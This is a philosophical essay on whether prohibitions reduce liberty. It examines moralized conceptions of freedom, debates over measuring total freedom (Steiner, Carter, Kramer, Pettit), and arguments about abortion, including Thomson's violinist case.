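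Even on this view, the third premise needs a small correction. The father who goes on smacking with a bad conscience has lost a moral permission, but he loses freedom from interference only if the prohibition is enforced or someone threatens to enforce it.

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this descriptive way of speaking with an example about fences, which Dominiak discusses. Victor, a villager, has a right of way across Fred's farm. William has no such right over Giles's farm, but he regularly walks across it because Giles tolerates it. Both farmers then put up fences that nobody can climb. Fred had no right to do this, but Giles did, and he had good reasons. On Nozick's view, Fred forces Victor to take another route but Giles does not force William. Cohen thought this plainly false, since neither man can get across.

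Dominiak tries to show that Cohen contradicts himself. If Giles forced William to go the long way round by putting up a fence, William's effort would be involuntary, which would violate his rights over his own labour. Giles would then have a duty not to put up the fence, but Cohen began by assuming that he may. The argument is valid, but it relies on the libertarian assumption that forcing someone to do something always violates his rights. Cohen can reject that assumption and say that Giles forces William to go round and is entitled to do so.

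Alan Wertheimer, whom Dominiak also quotes, took a middle position that seems more promising. In his version of the story, each farmer sells his villager a key to a gate in the fence. Victor can demand his money back, because Fred charged him for access he already had a right to, but William can't. So in one sense both farmers force the villagers to go round or pay, but in the sense that decides whether the bargain is binding, only Fred does. Wertheimer thought Nozick and Cohen had each insisted on one sense and denied the importance of the other.

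### The justly jailed prisoner

In *Against Moralized Freedom*, the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2013) raises two objections to the moralized view. One is that it conflicts with ordinary language. If a court justly convicts a man of a crime and armed guards hold him in a cell, the guards violate none of his rights. If only violations of rights can reduce a person's freedom, he is as free as he was before. Most people would not say that about a prisoner. Zwolinski admits that this problem isn't fatal, since ordinary usage may be imprecise or inconsistent, but he thinks that anyone who gives a familiar word a special meaning risks confusing both his readers and himself.

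Bader maintains in *Moralizing Liberty* (2018) that the prisoner objection can be answered, and his three-way division suggests how. The objection assumes that anyone who isn't unfree must be free. But the prisoner has no permission to leave, so he is *not-free* to leave. A defender of moralized liberty can therefore deny both that the prisoner is free to go and that the guards are infringing his liberty.

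This answer depends on the prisoner having a duty to stay in his cell. Some legal systems, including Germany's, do not make escape itself a crime. Suppose a prisoner has no duty to stay, and the guards have no duty to let him out. He then has permission to leave, and nobody violates his rights by holding him. Bader's definitions would make him free to leave but unable to, which is very close to what Zwolinski found absurd. Bader could reply that a justly sentenced man has a moral duty to serve his sentence, even where escape is not a crime.

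Even then, the three categories don't capture interference by other people. An accomplice of the man in the cell, under the same sentence, might have escaped and be living in another town. Both men are not-free to walk down the street, but only the accomplice can do it. Bader would say that the prisoner is unable to, which is true, but a broken leg could also make him unable to. To describe what the prison does to him, we need to say that other people are stopping him, and what he has lost is usually called freedom from interference. That supports Bentham's point about how people ordinarily use the word "liberty".

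### The circle

Zwolinski's other objection is more serious. Libertarians often defend rights over one's own body and property on the ground that these rights prevent interference. For example, an owner can paint her bedroom wall without asking a central planner. But this defence is circular if liberty means freedom from interference with what one has a right to do. We would then have these rights because they protect our liberty, and our liberty would consist of whatever these rights allow us to do. Zwolinski compares this to trusting the Bible because it comes from God, and believing in God because of what the Bible says. Cohen made the same charge against Nozick in 1995.

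Someone can escape the circle by starting from property rather than liberty. Zwolinski considers this position consistent but doesn't want to hold it. He supports private property because he believes it helps people direct their own lives, and he says he would reconsider if it led to the oppression of workers, for instance by letting employers control workers' political speech outside work. Nobody could discover such oppression if liberty were defined so that enforcing just property rights never restricted it.

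The political philosopher Ian Carter similarly wants to use freedom as an independent standard for judging theories of justice. Jan Liedtke (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice*, contrasts Carter's view, on which "freedom grounds justice", with definitions of freedom that depend on a theory of justice. Liedtke thinks political philosophers can use both kinds of definition, so long as they are clear about what each is for.

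Bader concedes that once justice is part of the definition of liberty, nobody can argue from liberty to a particular theory of justice without circularity. He calls appeals to moralized liberty in such an argument "dialectically ineffective". He applies this to Nozick's Chamberlain example, which presupposes the theory of property it was supposed to support.

He still thinks the moralized view captures an important reason to care about liberty. One reason to care is that opportunities are good for people. If that is the only reason, liberty is something to promote, like health, and the more valuable the opportunities the better. But people also think it is wrong to interfere with one another, even when the interference does little harm. Locking someone in a room for an hour wrongs her even if she had planned to spend that hour there reading. This second reason can't apply to everything anyone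 might want to do, since it is often right to interfere with a kidnapper, so it needs a narrower idea of liberty that leaves out acts others may properly stop.

In *Moralizing Liberty*, Bader adds that only a moralized conception can support the *presumption of liberty*, the principle that whoever interferes with others has to justify it. Bentham poses a problem for this claim because he accepted the presumption but defined liberty in non-moralized terms. Both would keep the law against murder, but Bentham would count the murderer's loss of freedom as a reason against it, outweighed by the victims' safety, while Bader would not count it as a reason at all.

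The difference matters in practice when nobody yet knows whether an act is wrong. A legislator who follows Bentham can ask for a justification straight away, since he counts the restriction as a loss of liberty whether or not the act is wrong. One who protects only moralized liberty must first find out whether people have a right to do what the law would forbid.

### Whether a chance to do wrong is worth having

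A chance to do wrong can be worth something to the person who has it, so it isn't necessarily odd to complain about losing it. A burglar who gets away with the silver may be better off for it, and even Bader, who defends the moralized view, accepts that a wrong act can be good for the agent. Pietro Intropi (2021), in *Moralised Definitions of Freedom, Autonomy, and the Personal Value of Opportunities*, calls what an opportunity contributes to someone's autonomy or wellbeing its *personal value*. He argues that the traditional criticisms of moralized freedom depend on this value.

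Whether losing a permission reduces someone's wellbeing is an easier question than whether it reduces her liberty. Suppose a tired mother's two-year-old keeps biting his brother, and a smack would stop him at once. She loses something useful when she is no longer permitted to smack him, and even a firm supporter of the ban can admit this.

Autonomy is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about what makes it valuable. Joseph Raz, whose account Intropi examines, held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. On that view, a person who can choose between several decent careers gains nothing from also being able to become a blackmailer. Others would answer that when a cashier is alone with an open till and leaves the money there, we learn something about her, and perhaps she learns something about herself. Her employer also shows trust in her by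 not locking it. This is a reasonable point, but it gets weaker as the wrong gets worse, since nobody would leave children unprotected so that potential kidnappers could practise self-restraint.

The cashier's case also supports the third premise less than it may seem to. She values the *opportunity* to steal, but she has never had *permission*. If her employer had told her to help herself, leaving the money alone wouldn't show that she was honest. So the opportunity has this kind of value only when the act is both possible and forbidden. When a society condemns an act without physically preventing it, people lose permission but keep the opportunity, and they gain a chance to resist temptation that they didn't have before. Someone who cares about such chances should worry more about locks and cameras than about moral condemnation.

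The mother and the burglar do lose something when they lose permission, or would if they had ever had it. It doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to preserve that permission for them. Bader says that an immoral option may be valuable without giving other people a reason to respect it. Zwolinski rejects Bader's definition of liberty but reaches much the same practical conclusion. In *Conceptual Claims Aren't Moral Claims* he gives the example of parents' freedom to mutilate their daughters' genitals, which he counts as a freedom but not one worthy of protection. They disagree about whether a ban takes away those parents' liberty, but neither thinks the parents have grounds for complaint.

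### When people disagree about what is wrong

Female genital mutilation is an easy case because almost everyone in these debates already agrees that it is wrong. There is seldom such agreement about newly condemned harms. When the Welsh ban came into force, a supporter could say that children have a claim not to be hit, so parents had lost no liberty. A critic could say that parents have a right to discipline their children gently, so the ban infringed their liberty. Both could be using Locke's definition of liberty, or Bader's, correctly. They disagree about whether a parent wrongs a toddler by tapping him on the behind.

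Bader shows that the same thing happens with wealth. An egalitarian can say that nobody has a right to make transfers that upset equality. If she then defines liberty by that theory, the state takes no liberty from Chamberlain's fans by stopping them from paying him, just as Nozick's state takes none from Ben by keeping him off Ann's field. Any theory of justice is fully compatible with liberty once someone has defined liberty to match it. Each side in the abortion dispute can likewise build its own answer into the definition of liberty. Locke's rule about animals leaves room for a similar dispute, since a butcher and a vegetarian could both accept that a man may destroy a creature he owns only for some nobler use, yet disagree about whether eating it is such a use.

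Even the slaveholders, the wolf in Lincoln's parable, could have used a moralized definition of liberty as the freedom to act within one's rights. They claimed that slaves were their lawful property, and did not generally claim a liberty to do whatever they liked to anyone. On that theory, a state that freed the slaves was violating their owners' rights, and a slave who ran away was stealing from his master, which he had no liberty to do. The people of Maryland could not have refuted this with a definition the slaveholders could accept, so they had to reject the belief that one human being can own another.

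So the moralized view can defeat the third premise only after people have settled which acts are wrong, and by then they have usually settled whether to forbid them. A society therefore can't use it to decide whether to condemn something new. The argument from liberty may also equivocate. Its third premise is most plausible if "liberty" means freedom from interference, which enforcing almost any prohibition reduces. The fourth, that liberty is an object of moral concern, is most plausible if "liberty" means the freedom to do what one has a right to do. If the meaning changes between the two premises, the conclusion that moral concern has contracted doesn't follow.

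Bentham's view lets her keep one meaning of "liberty" throughout. She can say that anyone who is interfered with loses something, and that morality should take account of every such loss, including a thief's. Both premises are then plausible, at least where society enforces its prohibitions. But the loss may be very small, and she would have to weigh it against the freedom that the same prohibition gives everybody else.

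## Whether the freedom gained makes up for the freedom lost

A law against kidnapping stops kidnappers from doing something they want to do, but it also lets everybody else walk home without a bodyguard. If everybody else gains more freedom than the kidnappers lose, the law increases total freedom. Someone who accepts Bentham's way of speaking can then resist the argument from liberty at its fifth step, by saying that concern for liberty hasn't contracted because there is more liberty overall, even though some people have lost some.

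This reply assumes that the total amount of freedom in a society can change, which Gray (1990), in *Aggregation and Distribution of Freedom*, calls the *variable-sum* view. On the rival *zero-sum* view, whenever one person gains freedom, others lose as much, so a society can redistribute freedom but never change the total.

### Limiting liberty for the sake of liberty

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the reply in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that an act is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, one that binds everybody alike. A wrong act hinders someone's freedom under such a law. Coercion hinders freedom too, but Kant concluded that it is consistent with freedom when it stops a wrong act, because it is then "a hindering of a hindrance to freedom". If Ben locks Ann in the cellar, a constable who holds Ben back while she climbs out is removing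 an obstacle to her freedom.

Kant defines freedom as independence from other people's choices, and he holds that everyone has an equal right to it. He doesn't argue that Ann gains more freedom than Ben loses, and he would say the same if ten people had locked her in. His argument also assumes that Ben's act is wrong, so, like moralized liberty, it can't help people who disagree about whether an act is wrong.

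In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that each person should have the most extensive total system of basic liberties that everyone can share, and that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. In his view, a government may not censor newspapers to make the economy grow faster, but it may limit a liberty if this strengthens the whole system. One of his examples was a debate in which nobody may speak until the chair calls on them. He thought freedom of speech would lose its value without such rules.

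The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973). He agreed that debates need rules but denied that the rules give people more liberty. Speakers lose the liberty to interrupt and gain a chance to be heard. Most people would accept that exchange because they value being heard more than interrupting, but they could not reach that judgment by measuring how much liberty each involves. Hart thought the same was true whenever liberties conflict.

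He also mentioned libel laws, which restrict speech to protect reputations. A ruined reputation is a harm, but the victim may still be free to do everything she could do before. A legislator who limits liberty only to protect liberty would have trouble defending such a law.

Rawls later stopped calling for the "most extensive" scheme of liberties and called for a "fully adequate" one. As Liedtke explains, he now selected the basic liberties by asking what people need to develop and exercise two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is good in life. He denied that freedom as such has "a preeminent value". This standard let him rank freedom of conscience above the freedom to interrupt, but in adopting it he largely conceded Hart's point that the ranking needs some value besides liberty.

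### Steiner's conservation law

Hart doubted that anyone could settle such conflicts by comparing amounts of liberty. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks that we can compare the totals and that they are always equal.

Steiner began with judgments about individuals. In *How Free* (1983) he asked whether we are certain that a poor farmer in the Appalachians has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. In a note he quoted Karl Marx, who wrote in 1842 that freedom of the press exists even in a land of censorship, because the government has it and the censor uses it every day.

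Steiner developed this thought in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person makes it impossible for her. Every action requires physical things, such as a body, a place to stand and perhaps a tool, for a particular time. A person is free to act when she controls all of those things, or would control them if she chose to act. Two people can't both control the same thing at the same time, so whatever one person gains, somebody else loses. Steiner calls this conclusion the Law of Conservation of Liberty. It denies that there can be "an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty" (quoted in the philosopher David Schmidtz's 1996 review, *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*).

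Suppose Ann and Ben live near a single bicycle, and there are two possible rides, one from 3:00 to 3:30 and one from 3:30 to 4:00.

| Who controls the bicycle | Rides Ann is free to take | Rides Ben is free to take | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, for the whole hour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann, then Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben, who has stolen it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Steiner measures a person's freedom by counting the acts she is free to do and the acts others prevent her from doing, then dividing the first number by the total. When Ann has the bicycle for the whole hour, her score is 2/2 and Ben's is 0/2. When they take turns, each scores 1/2. The scores always add up to one, so a law against stealing bicycles affects who is free to ride but not the total amount of freedom.

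Inventions don't raise the total amount of freedom either. Steiner points out that nobody in classical Athens could fetch a beer from the refrigerator. A modern person can fetch one from her own, but her neighbour will stop her from fetching one from his. Each new refrigerator makes its owner free to use it and everybody else unfree to do so.

Steiner's law supports the argument from liberty in one way, because it implies that protecting anyone's freedom takes an equal amount from other people. But it also implies that the total amount of liberty never changes. A society that forbids a thousand harms has as much freedom as one that forbids none, and people can only argue about who should have it. Schmidtz notices that this spares Steiner a familiar problem, since nobody can justify invading a few people's liberty by claiming that it increases the total.

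### How the totals could differ

Schmidtz found the zero-sum view "uncompelling", and his objection starts from one of Steiner's own examples. Steiner wrote that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete for the 1990 Wimbledon singles title, but that they can't both have been free to win it. Schmidtz argues that although they can't both concede a match against each other, each is free to concede as long as neither intends to, since nobody is stopping him. In the same way, a passenger can be free to take a certain seat on a bus simply because nobody else is going to take it.

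If that is right, the bicycle's total can vary. Suppose it is unlocked and neither Ann nor Ben wants to ride it. Each would succeed if they tried, so each is free to take both rides, and the total is 4. Now suppose each puts a padlock on the bicycle and keeps the key. Neither can ride, and the total is 0. A rule against padlocking other people's bicycles would then make somebody free to ride again.

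Steiner could answer that each padlock gives its owner control over whether the bicycle stays where it is. This is reasonable, and it shows how much depends on which acts we count. He could also answer that if both people had tried to take the unlocked bicycle, one would have failed. This answer is weaker, because it doesn't show that anybody is now preventing either of them from taking it.

Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer both think that one society can have more freedom than another. Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) gave the first systematic account of such judgments. Kramer's chief aim in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) was to establish that we can measure each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Matthew Kramer*.

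Steiner counts only physical impossibility as a loss of freedom, so on his view a robber who says "Your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that Carter accounts for such threats by counting combinations of acts. The victim is free to keep the money and free to go home, but he isn't free to do both. Laws that threaten punishment work the same way. The Welsh mother can still smack her child, but she may no longer be able to smack him in front of a police officer and then spend the evening at home.

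If we measure freedom by counting the combinations of actions open to people, it is hard to believe that gains and losses always match. If the police disarm a robber, the victim regains every plan that involves keeping his money and being alive tomorrow, and the robber loses the plans that involve shooting the victim. There need not be as many plans lost as regained.

Kramer also concludes that the total amount of freedom can vary, but by a different argument. He identifies freedom with ability, and says that a person is unfree only when other people prevent something she could otherwise have done. A woman who can't walk because of an illness is neither free nor unfree to walk. If a doctor cures her, she becomes free to walk, and nobody else has to become less free.

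In *A Critique of "A Critique of Lester's Account of Liberty"*, the libertarian writer J. C. Lester rejects the idea of liberty as simple freedom of action because it is zero-sum, and libertarians want something that everyone can have more of. He defines liberty instead as the absence of costs that people initiate and impose on one another. If Ann's bonfire fills Ben's house with smoke, the fire imposes a cost on Ben, and a ban on it would impose one on Ann, who wants to keep warm. Lester would choose whatever arrangement makes the total cost smallest. This definition allows total liberty to increase, but we have to compare how badly Ann wants the fire with how badly Ben wants clean air, which is close to what Hart said people would have to do.

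### Abolition as a sum

The abolition of slavery in the United States, which Zwolinski examines in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, ought to be the easiest case for anyone who thinks a prohibition can increase freedom. Abolition released about 12 per cent of the population from bondage, and he writes that if anything could make a country freer, surely that did. The increase would be obvious if nobody else's freedom had changed, but slaveholders lost some. The first three losses in the table are Zwolinski's examples, and the sale of families is a fourth.

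| What the enslaved gained | What slaveholders lost |
|---|---|
| Control of their own labour | Forcing people to work |
| Leaving a plantation without a pass | Physically restraining people who tried to leave |
| Some legal protection against assault | Beating people without fear of the law |
| Keeping their families together | Selling husbands, wives and children apart |

Zwolinski thinks it was good that slaveholders lost these freedoms, since using them violated the rights of the enslaved. But he can't see how anyone would subtract the freedom lost from the freedom gained, because he doesn't know what unit to measure freedom in.

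Counting the people who gain and lose freedom can give the wrong answer about whether the gain makes up for the loss. It gives the right answer for abolishing American slavery. The 1860 census recorded nearly 4 million slaves and about 400,000 slaveholders, so about ten people gained freedom for each one who lost some. But if a thousand villagers jointly owned one slave, a thousand people would lose a freedom when she left and only one would gain any, yet they would still have to let her go. Zwolinski similarly objects that anyone who wants to maximize freedom in general must be willing to sacrifice the liberty of a few whenever enough other people benefit.

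Another way to compare freedoms is to count the acts that each restriction prevents. Zwolinski borrows the philosopher Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with Albania under communism. Suppose Londoners can vote and practise their religion, and Albanians cannot. But Albania has few traffic lights, and the few people who own cars can drive more or less as they please. Zwolinski imagines that red lights stop Londoners 18,623,545 times in a year, whereas denying people the vote stops them only 42,658 times. Yet hardly anybody would conclude that traffic lights are the greater threat to freedom.

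We could count kinds of act instead, such as voting and driving through junctions, but then we have to decide what makes something a single kind. Marrying the person of one's choice could be one act, or an enormous number of acts over several decades. Zwolinski objects that even if everybody agreed on how to count, the freedom to follow one's conscience in religion would matter no more on this measure than the freedom to count the blades of grass on one's lawn.

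A driver who waits a minute at a red light can still do almost everything she had planned for the day and for the rest of her life, while an Albanian imprisoned for praying can't. So if we count whole plans, as Carter's combinations let us do, London may rank above Albania without anyone having to decide that religion matters more than driving.

Slavery is a harder case. Suppose a master and a slave each have three independent yes-or-no choices to make tomorrow, such as whether to work, whether to go into town and whether to visit a sister. If both are free, each has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans, for a total of 16. If the master controls all six choices, he can combine them in 2⁶ = 64 ways, while the slave has only the one plan he picks for her, for a total of 65. On this count, abolition reduces freedom from 65 to 16. If we count choices instead of plans, there are six both before and after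 abolition, as we would expect from Steiner's law.

This example exaggerates what masters could do, since they couldn't watch everyone all day and giving orders took up their own time. Carter's measure is also more elaborate. But the example shows that someone who knows abolition was right can still get any answer she likes about the total, depending on what she counts. Carter, who has published a book called *La libertà eguale* ("equal freedom"), could say that what matters is how much freedom each person has, and that 8 and 8 is better than 64 and 1. Steiner could agree. That is a good reason to abolish slavery, but it is a reason of fairness, and it would be just as good if abolition had reduced the total.

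### Giving some freedoms more weight

Most people who believe abolition increased freedom are probably thinking of how important each freedom was. A mother's freedom to keep her child seems far more important than a trader's freedom to sell him. So we might give each freedom a weight before adding them up.

Steiner pointed out that if options can have negative weights, gaining a freedom can make someone less free. Suppose a woman he calls Blue is free to do two things, worth +10 and +8, and other people prevent her from doing a third, worth −9. Her freedom totals 18, but it would fall to 9 if they stopped preventing her. Steiner concluded that nobody may use negative weights. Schmidtz thinks the mistake is instead to weight the option by how bad the act is. If the third act is jumping out of a third-floor window, jumping is very bad for her, but merely *being able* to jump does her no harm.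 The option should therefore get a weight of about zero, which leaves her total at about 18.

On Schmidtz's view we could likewise give the freedom to whip people a weight of zero, and abolition would then be almost entirely a gain in freedom. But a slaveholder would reject that weight. We would have to tell him that whipping people is wrong, or that his interest in doing it doesn't count, and after that we would hardly need to add up the freedoms gained and lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about whether the idea of overall freedom adds anything once we have weighted each option by other values, since we could just recommend the valuable freedoms directly.

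Philosophers who measure freedom disagree about whether to accept such weights. Kramer allows the value of particular freedoms to affect the measure. In *Freedom Without Trimmings* (2022), Carter and Steiner argue that his method creates conceptual problems, and they prefer a measure that leaves value out. This fits Carter's wish to use freedom as an independent standard, discussed in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). But a measure without weights does little to explain why abolition mattered, and adding them makes the measure depend on moral judgments that the slaveholder rejects.

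### Freedom as having no master

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to subtract the freedom lost from the freedom gained, because doing so compares the wrong things. On the *republican* view, whose leading defender is Philip Pettit, a person is free when nobody *dominates* them, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over them. The name comes from the Roman republic, not the American party.

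Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes with her, but he could whenever he liked, so she has to hope that he stays in a good mood. Pettit says that this power makes her unfree even if he never uses it. Officials who enforce a law, by contrast, can interfere with people without dominating them, provided the law binds everyone and the public can force the government to take their interests into account.

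On this view abolition is a clear gain. The enslaved stopped being subject to an owner's will. The slaveholder lost his power over them but did not acquire a master of his own, provided the law that stopped him was not itself arbitrary, so no loss of the same kind offsets their gain. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit allows that a fair law reduces the range of choices in which people can enjoy their freedom, as a lack of money might, but he holds that it doesn't make them dominated. A slaveholder, or a parent in Wales, therefore has fewer options than before. In *Freedom and Harmony* Pettit also rejects the picture of society as a zero-sum game in which my getting ahead always holds you back.

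The size of the gain depends on what replaced slavery. Mississippi passed laws in 1865 that required freed people to have written proof of employment and allowed officials to arrest workers who left before their contracts ended. Someone who had to stay on good terms with one employer or risk arrest was no longer owned but was still dominated to a considerable extent.

Carter and Kramer don't think they need a new kind of freedom to explain this. A slave who must flatter her master for permission to visit her sister can't both make the visit and refrain from flattering him, as a free woman can. She is also more likely to suffer interference later, because even a kind master may lose his temper or die in debt. Both facts reduce her freedom from interference. Carter says that republicans have failed to find the third way between positive and negative freedom that they promised.

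Republicans reply that a low probability of interference isn't enough for freedom. A wife may be quite certain that her husband will never stop her from taking a job, but if the law and local custom allow him to, she still depends on his goodwill, and employers may treat her accordingly. Their critics answer that interference is never *impossible*, since anybody might be stabbed on the way to the shops. Republicans then say that people must be unable to interfere *with impunity*, but it isn't clear how likely punishment has to be, or whether pedestrians are free if seven stabbings in ten lead to a prosecution.

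Groups raise a similar problem. Almost any majority could dominate a minority if its members acted together, so everyone may be dominated. Frank Lovett and Pettit answered in 2018 that only groups whose members know each other's intentions and have an obvious way of acting together have dominating power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this somewhat ad hoc and points out that large enough groups would still qualify.

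These difficulties matter less for slavery, where an owner could do nearly anything to a slave with impunity, than for smaller reforms. The smacking ban limits what a parent may do to a toddler, but the parent still decides when the child eats, where he lives and whether he may go outside. Republicans can say that the ban makes the parent's power less arbitrary. But to say how much freer the child is, they would need a way to measure domination, and would then face many of the same problems as Carter.

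### When the protected being gains no freedom

All these accounts are about beings that can act. Since 2018, Swiss law has required cooks to stun a lobster before boiling it. The lobster dies either way, and the law doesn't let it do anything in its last minutes that it couldn't do before. The cook is no longer free to drop a conscious lobster into the pot. If we count only freedom, the law brings a small loss and no gain.

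Supporters of the Swiss law against boiling lobsters without stunning them first care about the lobster's pain. Bentham could accept this as a reason to limit liberty, because he thought things other than liberty could outweigh it. But Rawls's original rule allows limits on liberty only for the sake of liberty, so someone who accepts it can't defend the law by pointing to what the lobster gains. Kant's argument doesn't apply to the law either, since the cook isn't hindering anyone's free choice. Kant did think cruelty to animals was wrong, but mainly because it dulls people's sympathy and so makes them treat one another worse.

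Some protected animals gain more freedom of action than others. A hen moved from a small cage to a barn can walk about and spread her wings, both of which the farmer had physically prevented. An oyster, by contrast, attaches itself to a hard surface when very young and normally stays there for life, so if we stop harvesting oysters, the most an oyster gains is more time to open and close its shell.

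The Welsh toddler can act, but most of what he gains from the smacking ban is not freedom. He may now be a little freer to bite his brother if his mother used to smack him for it, but people supported the ban to spare him pain and fear, not to give him that freedom.

An early fetus can't choose or do anything, so a ban on abortion gives it no freedom of action now. A supporter of the ban could point out that if the fetus survives, it will probably have decades of freedom as a child and an adult, which killing it would take away. This could be a very large gain. But a couple who use contraception also prevent decades of possible freedom, and few people think the law should stop them for the sake of the child they might have had. To treat the two cases differently, the supporter has to say that the fetus is already somebody who can lose a future, whereas before conception there is nobody. That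 is a claim about the fetus's moral standing, which she can't establish by adding up freedom.

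## Fetal personhood and bodily autonomy

Even if a supporter of an abortion ban establishes that a fetus has moral standing, she must still argue for several further steps before concluding that a woman must stay pregnant. The word "personhood" tends to obscure these steps.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion*, "person" can mean either a member of the human species or a being that counts fully for moral purposes, as an ordinary adult does. A human fetus belongs to the species, but people dispute whether it counts fully. Counting fully means much more than having moral standing, which most people would grant a cow.

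Each step takes a different permission away.

| Step | Who loses a permission | What they may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| The fetus has standing | Everyone | Ignore its interests |
| It has a claim that nobody kill it | Everyone | Kill it without a justification such as self-defence |
| It has a claim that the pregnant woman sustain it, so she has a duty to | The woman | End the pregnancy |
| The state enforces her duty | The woman and anyone who helps her | End the pregnancy lawfully |

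The third row combines the claim and the duty because they are a single relation in Hohfeld's scheme, and only the pregnant woman can sustain an early fetus. The other steps do not follow automatically from one another. A cow may have standing without a claim that nobody kill it, and a dying stranger may have a claim that nobody kill him but no claim to your blood. Even if a woman has a moral duty to stay pregnant, it might be better to leave the decision to her conscience than to enforce the duty by law.

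### Thomson's violinist

In *A Defense of Abortion*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) denied that a right to life gives a fetus the right to use a woman's body. Mahon writes in *Innocent Burdens* that hers is the most reprinted article on abortion ever written, and that the debate before it was largely about whether the fetus is a person. Thomson thought that a newly fertilised egg is no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree, but she granted for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person from conception.

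Thomson asks you to imagine waking up in hospital, back to back with a famous violinist who has a fatal kidney ailment. The Society of Music Lovers has discovered that you alone have the right blood type to help, so its members have kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into your kidneys. He will die if you unplug yourself now, but he will recover if you stay connected for nine months. The hospital director is sorry about the kidnapping, but tells you that the violinist's right to life outweighs your right to decide what happens in and to your body. Thomson expects you to find this outrageous.

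Thomson explains why by asking what a right to life includes. If only the touch of Henry Fonda's cool hand could cure her of a fatal illness, it would be kind of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to it. So a right to life does not include a right to everything one needs to stay alive. Thomson suggests that it is a right not to be killed *unjustly*, rather than a right not to be killed at all, because unplugging yourself from the violinist kills him but does him no injustice. An opponent of abortion then has to show that abortion is unjust, and the fact that the fetus is a person is not enough to show this.

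Thomson does not defend every abortion. She thinks it would be indecent for a woman who is seven months pregnant to have one just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also thinks that if the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, at no risk to you, it would be indecent to refuse, but that he would still have no claim to the hour. Similarly, a boy who eats a whole box of chocolates in front of his little brother is greedy, but if the box was given only to him, he takes nothing that belongs to his brother. If she is right about the hour, you can lose a permission without anybody gaining a claim, which the proof about Ann and Ben did not cover.

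The philosopher David Boonin makes a similar argument about the law, using a real case that the legal philosopher Kate Greasley describes in *Review of David Boonin, Beyond Roe* (2021). Robert McFall had aplastic anaemia and was likely to die without a bone marrow transplant. His cousin David Shimp was a potential match but refused to donate. In 1978 a Pennsylvania judge declined to force him. Boonin expects most readers to agree with the judge, and argues that if they do, they should also oppose laws that force women to sustain a fetus.

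### Whether the woman is responsible

One objection to Thomson's violinist example is that you did nothing to become attached to the violinist, whereas most pregnant women chose to have sex. On this view, the example defends abortion only after rape.

Thomson raises this objection herself. She imagines that people-seeds drift through the air like pollen and take root in carpets. You fit the best mesh screens you can buy, but one is defective and a seed gets in. She thinks the resulting person has no right to use your house, even though you could have lived with bare floors or sealed windows. The analogy is persuasive for a couple whose contraception failed, but less so for a couple who used none. Thomson allows that in some cases the fetus may have a right to use the woman's body.

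A critic can compare pregnancy to an accident in which I knock a stranger into a river and so have to pull him out. Defenders of abortion often reply that the stranger was better off before I knocked him in, whereas the fetus did not exist before it needed help, so the woman has not made it worse off. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter, because parents do not make a baby worse off by conceiving it either, and most people think they owe it care.

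Boonin adapts the McFall case to meet the objection. Suppose Shimp runs wildly around McFall's hospital room, knowing that the floor is slippery, and falls onto a machine that begins transferring his marrow to McFall. Boonin thinks the law should still let Shimp disconnect himself. Greasley is less sure what to say about cases in which Shimp starts out attached to the machine.

The objection from responsibility could explain why many opponents of abortion make an exception for rape. Scarfone (2020), in *Incoherent Abortion Exceptions*, argues that this exception contradicts their usual reason for opposing abortion, that a right to life outweighs a right to bodily autonomy. A fetus conceived in rape has the same right to life as any other. If rape justifies an exception because it violates the woman's autonomy, then autonomy can outweigh life. Trauma doesn't explain the exception either. Suppose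 a woman conceives willingly, and the same man rapes her a week later. She is pregnant and traumatised, but the usual exception doesn't cover her.

An opponent can answer that only a woman who consented to sex has a duty to continue the pregnancy. Scarfone draws on Little's *Abortion, Intimacy, and the Duty to Gestate* (1999) to reply that consenting to sex with a partner is not consenting to carry a fetus, who would be a third party. Scarfone also says that the opponent's answer abandons the principle that life outweighs autonomy. That's true, but the opponent wouldn't be contradicting herself. She would be agreeing with Thomson that the right to life is not enough, and basing her argument on responsibility.

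She could also keep the principle and say that only the gravest violations of autonomy outweigh life. Scarfone thinks any such line would be arbitrary. But people often draw sensible lines across a continuous range, and the two ends of a gradual change can still differ, as in Thomson's example of an acorn growing into an oak.

Dworkin explained these exceptions differently. As Greasley recounts in *Prenatal Personhood and Life's Intrinsic Value*, Dworkin thought that most people who make them do not really believe the fetus has rights. They object to abortion because they believe it insults the intrinsic value of human life, much as they might object to destroying a great painting. Greasley disagrees and argues that the two sides really do dispute personhood. If Dworkin was right about even some opponents of abortion, the ban they want would take a permission away from women without extending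 moral standing to anyone.

### Killing and letting die

Greasley considers another objection more fundamental. Shimp let McFall die, but abortion seems to kill the fetus, and killing is much harder to justify than failing to save someone. Even if I am free to keep money that would save a starving stranger, I am not free to poison him.

Boonin replies that some methods of abortion only remove the fetus, while others kill it directly, and that most people see no moral difference between them. (Most abortions in the United States now use pills, which fit the idea of withdrawing support better than surgery does.) He changes the McFall case so that a doctor can free Shimp only by killing McFall painlessly in his sleep. Boonin thinks the doctor may kill McFall, because McFall would be dead without Shimp's marrow and has no right to it, so the killing leaves him no worse off than he has a right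 to be.

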